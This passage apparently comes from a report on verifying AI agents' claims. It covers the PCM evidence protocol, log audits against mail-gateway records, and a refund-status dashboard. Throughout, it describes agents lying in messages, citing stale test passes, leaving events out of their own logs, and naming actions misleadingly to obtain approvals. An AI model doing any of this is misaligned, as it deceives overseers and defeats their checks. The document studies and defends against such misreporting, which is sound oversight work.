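Sauron is a tool for grading agents, and two of its features would cause problems if it were used to show users an agent's status. It needs a list of requirements, on average 26 for each run in the second test, but most users supply a single sentence. It also marks a requirement as unmet if it runs out of budget before deciding whether the requirement is met. This is a cautious way to grade, but a user needs to know whether the agent failed or the checker ran out of budget.

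### A separate verdict for unproven claims

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for messages between agents that distinguishes these two cases. In its first example, an agent asks another agent to refund $120 on an order, saying that a person named Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 and that the refund software has passed its tests. The receiving agent has only the sender's word for both claims. A digital signature would show who sent the message, but not whether the sender is telling the truth.

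In PCM, the agent doesn't run important tools itself. A separate program runs them and sends the results to another program, the signer, which keeps a log that the agent can't write to. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log entries that support each claim, and the signer signs the whole message. The receiver's software checks the signature and entries in about a millisecond and marks each claim "proven", "failed" or "unproven". A claim is proven if the log contains a suitable record from a source other than the agent. It is failed if it is malformed or no record supports it, and unproven if it comes without evidence or the only evidence is the agent's own report.

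The message as a whole then gets the verdict "accept", "accept-unproven" or "reject". A receiver should treat an "accept-unproven" message as testimony. When Ghosh stripped the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 received this verdict, so honest agents were not treated as liars for lacking evidence.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs of the software, of which 712 contained lies.

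| Verdict on the 712 lies | Number |
|---|---|
| Reject | 626 |
| Accept-unproven | 76 |
| Accept | 10 |

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a common format for such messages, doesn't check their content, so a receiver relying on it alone would have accepted all 712. Ghosh also built models of six existing protocols from their specifications, and the models accepted between 504 and 712.

All ten lies that PCM accepted cited genuine records of states that were no longer current. In five, the agent cited a test pass from before the code changed and the tests failed. In the other five, the agent cited the first version of a file that had been written twice.

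Ghosh set four targets beforehand, and PCM missed two. It was supposed to accept no lies but accepted 1.4% of them, and it was supposed to prove at least 99% of the honest claims but proved 76 of 78. In the two claims it failed to prove, the agent had contacted a web server that returned "not found", which the log recorded as a failure although the contact had taken place. Ghosh wrote both the protocol and the lies, and ran everything on one computer, so the 1.4% is not an estimate of how often PCM would fail in ordinary use.

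PCM can also prove only four kinds of claim: that certain tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a certain server, and that the agent wrote a certain file. PCM therefore cannot prove an agent's claim that a refund has been issued.

### Evidence in tools already on sale

Some coding agents attach evidence to their reports. OpenAI's Codex cites terminal logs, and Google's Antigravity produces "artifacts" such as task plans and screenshots. This evidence is better than a bare summary, but users still have to work out what kind of state it shows. A log line from an upload command is an acknowledgement, while a later listing of the files on the server is a read-back. A task plan shows only what the agent intended to do.

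Jarmak describes a system at the software company Vercel that labels each run of its coding agents "success", "flawed", "blocked" or "manual", and requires a person to approve every change before it joins the main code. The labels describe how a run ended, separately from the state of the work itself.

### A refund of $120, step by step

In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to answer customers, and a manager follows its work on a screen. The agent tells a customer that it has issued a $120 refund. A program with fixed rules, not the language model, writes the line that the manager sees.

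| What the program has | Label | Source and time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's request, and nothing else yet | Refund of $120 requested, not confirmed | Agent's request, 14:02:10 |
| An acknowledgement | Refund of $120 accepted for processing, not confirmed | Payment service's reply, 14:02:11 |
| The refund's record, with the status "issued" | Refund of $120 issued | Payment service's record R-204, read at 14:03:00 |
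| The same record, but no newer reading since the connection failed | Refund of $120 issued when last read, may be out of date | Payment service's record R-204, read at 14:03:00 |
| Only the agent's message, with no request or record to match | Agent reports a refund of $120, no supporting record found | Agent's message, 14:02:15 |

The first two labels describe a commanded state and a reported state, and only the third describes a confirmed one. Before showing the third label, the program must check that the record carries the identifier the payment service gave this request, and that the order number, amount and currency match. If the customer had already received a $120 refund for the same order last week, a program that searched only by order and amount would find that refund and wrongly confirm the new one.

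The fourth label matters because a refund can be reversed, for example if the customer's bank returns the money because the card account is closed. Like a quality flag on a power grid, the label changes when a reading gets too old. The shop has to choose that age limit, which might be ten minutes for a refund still in progress and a day for one that went through last month.

"No supporting record found" is a weaker claim than "no refund exists", because the program may have failed to reach the payment service or looked under the wrong order. If it can read a complete list of the shop's refunds and this one isn't there, it can display "no refund exists". If the agent's amount differs from the recorded one, the label should show both, as in "Agent reports $120, payment service's record shows $12", so that a manager can act on it at once.

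If no acknowledgement arrives within, say, thirty seconds, the first label should change to "outcome unknown" rather than "failed", because a manager who reads "failed" may send the refund again by hand and pay the customer twice.

### A valid log with a missing entry

These labels cover only the refunds that the agent reported or requested through the recorded channel. If the agent issued a refund another way, the screen would not show it, however carefully the labels were worded.

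In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) constructs a case of the same problem with emails, in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one. The log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments. But the firm's mail gateway, the server that all outgoing mail must pass through, shows four such emails from the agent's account.

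The signature shows that the entries are authentic, but it cannot reveal an event that nobody entered. Zhao proves this with two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so no rule based only on the log can tell them apart. The log's likelihood ratio for the missing email, the measure used for the valve light, is therefore 1, and more signatures on the same entries would not change it.

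An auditor can check an agent's log of sent emails against a record the agent doesn't write, such as the email gateway's. The comparison shows logged emails that the gateway never carried and emails it carried that the log omits. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

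A second record has limits too. The fourth email might have come from a person using the same account, so Zhao classifies it as undecidable and recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message. The comparison also works only if no email can bypass the gateway. Zhao did not test the method on real agents.

Checking a claim against the system's records can disprove it more easily than support it. One external email without approval is enough to refute "a person approves every external email", as long as the list of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any exception. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

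For the shop, the second record is the payment service's own list of refunds. A line at the top of the manager's screen could read "Agent reported 14 refunds today, payment service shows 15". The manager would then know that something was missing, though not what had happened.

### A true reading of the wrong thing

In the "deployed and healthy" case, the health check was accurate but came from the old version of the service. Jarmak's rule for this is that a result and the record of its verification must refer to the same fixed version.

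A program can match versions fairly easily by comparing two numbers, but Ghosh needed several attempts to match the content of a claim. An early draft of PCM accepted as proof a person's approval of any action with the right name. But agents name their own actions. An agent could call a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", have Alice approve it, and then truthfully report that she had approved "refund-81-approved". Ghosh then required the approval to be linked to a record of the action itself.

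In the first round of tests, PCM accepted messages that asked for more than the person had approved, or for something different. For example, it accepted a request for a $50 refund when the person had approved $5. The approvals were genuine, but the software left it to the receiver to compare the amounts. Ghosh then added a check that the approval covers the specific request.

A similar problem affects tests. A programmer can write a command that runs tests and reports success even if they fail. PCM rejects such commands, but it can't determine whether an acceptable command runs any tests that matter, so the receiver has to decide in advance which tests count.

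To guard against stale readings, Ghosh proposes that the receiver set an age limit and apply it to the oldest record, because a sender can always add a newer one. A receiver that knows when the code last changed can also refuse evidence from before then. In a planned version of PCM, a message would carry every log entry from the cited event onwards, which would expose a later failure of the same tests. The message would still not show a change that someone else made outside the agent's run.

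### Outcomes that no system records

A payment service can show that it issued a refund, but usually not that the money reached the customer, because only her bank has that record. The label "issued" is correct, but a manager may read it as "the customer has her money", just as the woman with the smart lock read "Locked" as "the house is shut". The screen could add "arrival at the customer's bank not visible here".

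Other claims concern what happened only in the agent's processing or in a person's mind. Suppose an agent reports that it reviewed forty contracts and found no unusual clauses. The trace can show that it opened all forty, and receipts can tie any problem it reports to a passage. But the agent has no passage to cite when it finds no problems. PCM has the same limit, because the sender chooses which records to disclose and so can't prove that something never happened. The best available check is probably to plant known problems, as Smyth and colleagues did, although this doesn't confirm any single review.

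Records can verify only part of an approval. In one of Zhao's examples, the log shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window from a user's account. The firm's authorisation server, which issues binding approvals, has no matching entry, so the email broke the firm's policy. A matching entry would have verified the approval, but no record could show whether the person understood what she was approving.

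Zhao proposes narrowing the claim until an auditor can check it against records. "A person approves every external email" becomes the claim that every external email with an attachment sent in March was covered by an approval specifying the recipient and the file, under the third version of a named policy. But a customer who hears the original sentence probably imagines somebody reading each email, and the narrower claim allows one approval to cover a batch. The narrower claim helps people who read the small print, but the firm could mislead everyone else if it keeps advertising the broad version.

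### When the mark is itself an unverified display

The word "issued" on the manager's screen is also a displayed state, so it too can be wrong. If the program that reads the payment service crashes, or a developer mistakenly wires the label to the acknowledgement, the screen may still look normal. Each of these designs requires the user to trust another component instead of the agent. EC-Agent depends on the program that records the agent's steps, and Zhao's method depends on the gateway. In PCM, anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge messages, approvals and log entries.

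The usual reply is that the new component is smaller and simpler than a language model and doesn't read untrusted text, so engineers can protect and test it more easily. Ghosh recommends running the signer under a different user account or on a different machine from the agent. Outside witnesses can also countersign the log, which makes it harder to show different histories to different people. To look for errors in the checking software, Ghosh compared two separately written versions. In the first full run, they gave different results on 5 of 879 messages because they handled an extremely large numeric value differently. After a correction, they gave the same results on all 926 messages. Such a comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share.

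A mark also needs testing in use. Jarmak recommends testing an agent's permissions by trying a forbidden action to check that the system refuses it and a permitted one to check that it works. The shop could test its labels the same way. Once a week, it could give the program one claim about a refund that exists and one about a refund that doesn't, and check whether the labels differ. A label that has only ever shown "issued" may be reliable, or, like the valve light, it may not reflect the actual state.

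A mark that confirms reports can reduce the number of false ones a manager accepts, although it could do harm if it stops her from checking. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 reports are false, and that without any mark she investigates 300 at random and recognises every false one among them. She catches 21 and accepts 49. Suppose instead that a program marks all the true reports as confirmed, along with 10 of the false ones by mistake. If she investigates only the 60 unmarked reports, a fifth as many as before, she accepts 10 false reports instead of 49.

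In this example, she would be worse off with the mark only if it wrongly confirmed more than 49 of the 70 false reports. The comparison changes if the remaining errors are more expensive than the ones the program catches. A check that reliably finds missing $20 refunds but confirms a $50,000 transfer to the wrong account would reduce the number of errors and could still increase the loss. For large amounts, the shop could require a person to open the payment service's record, whatever the label shows.
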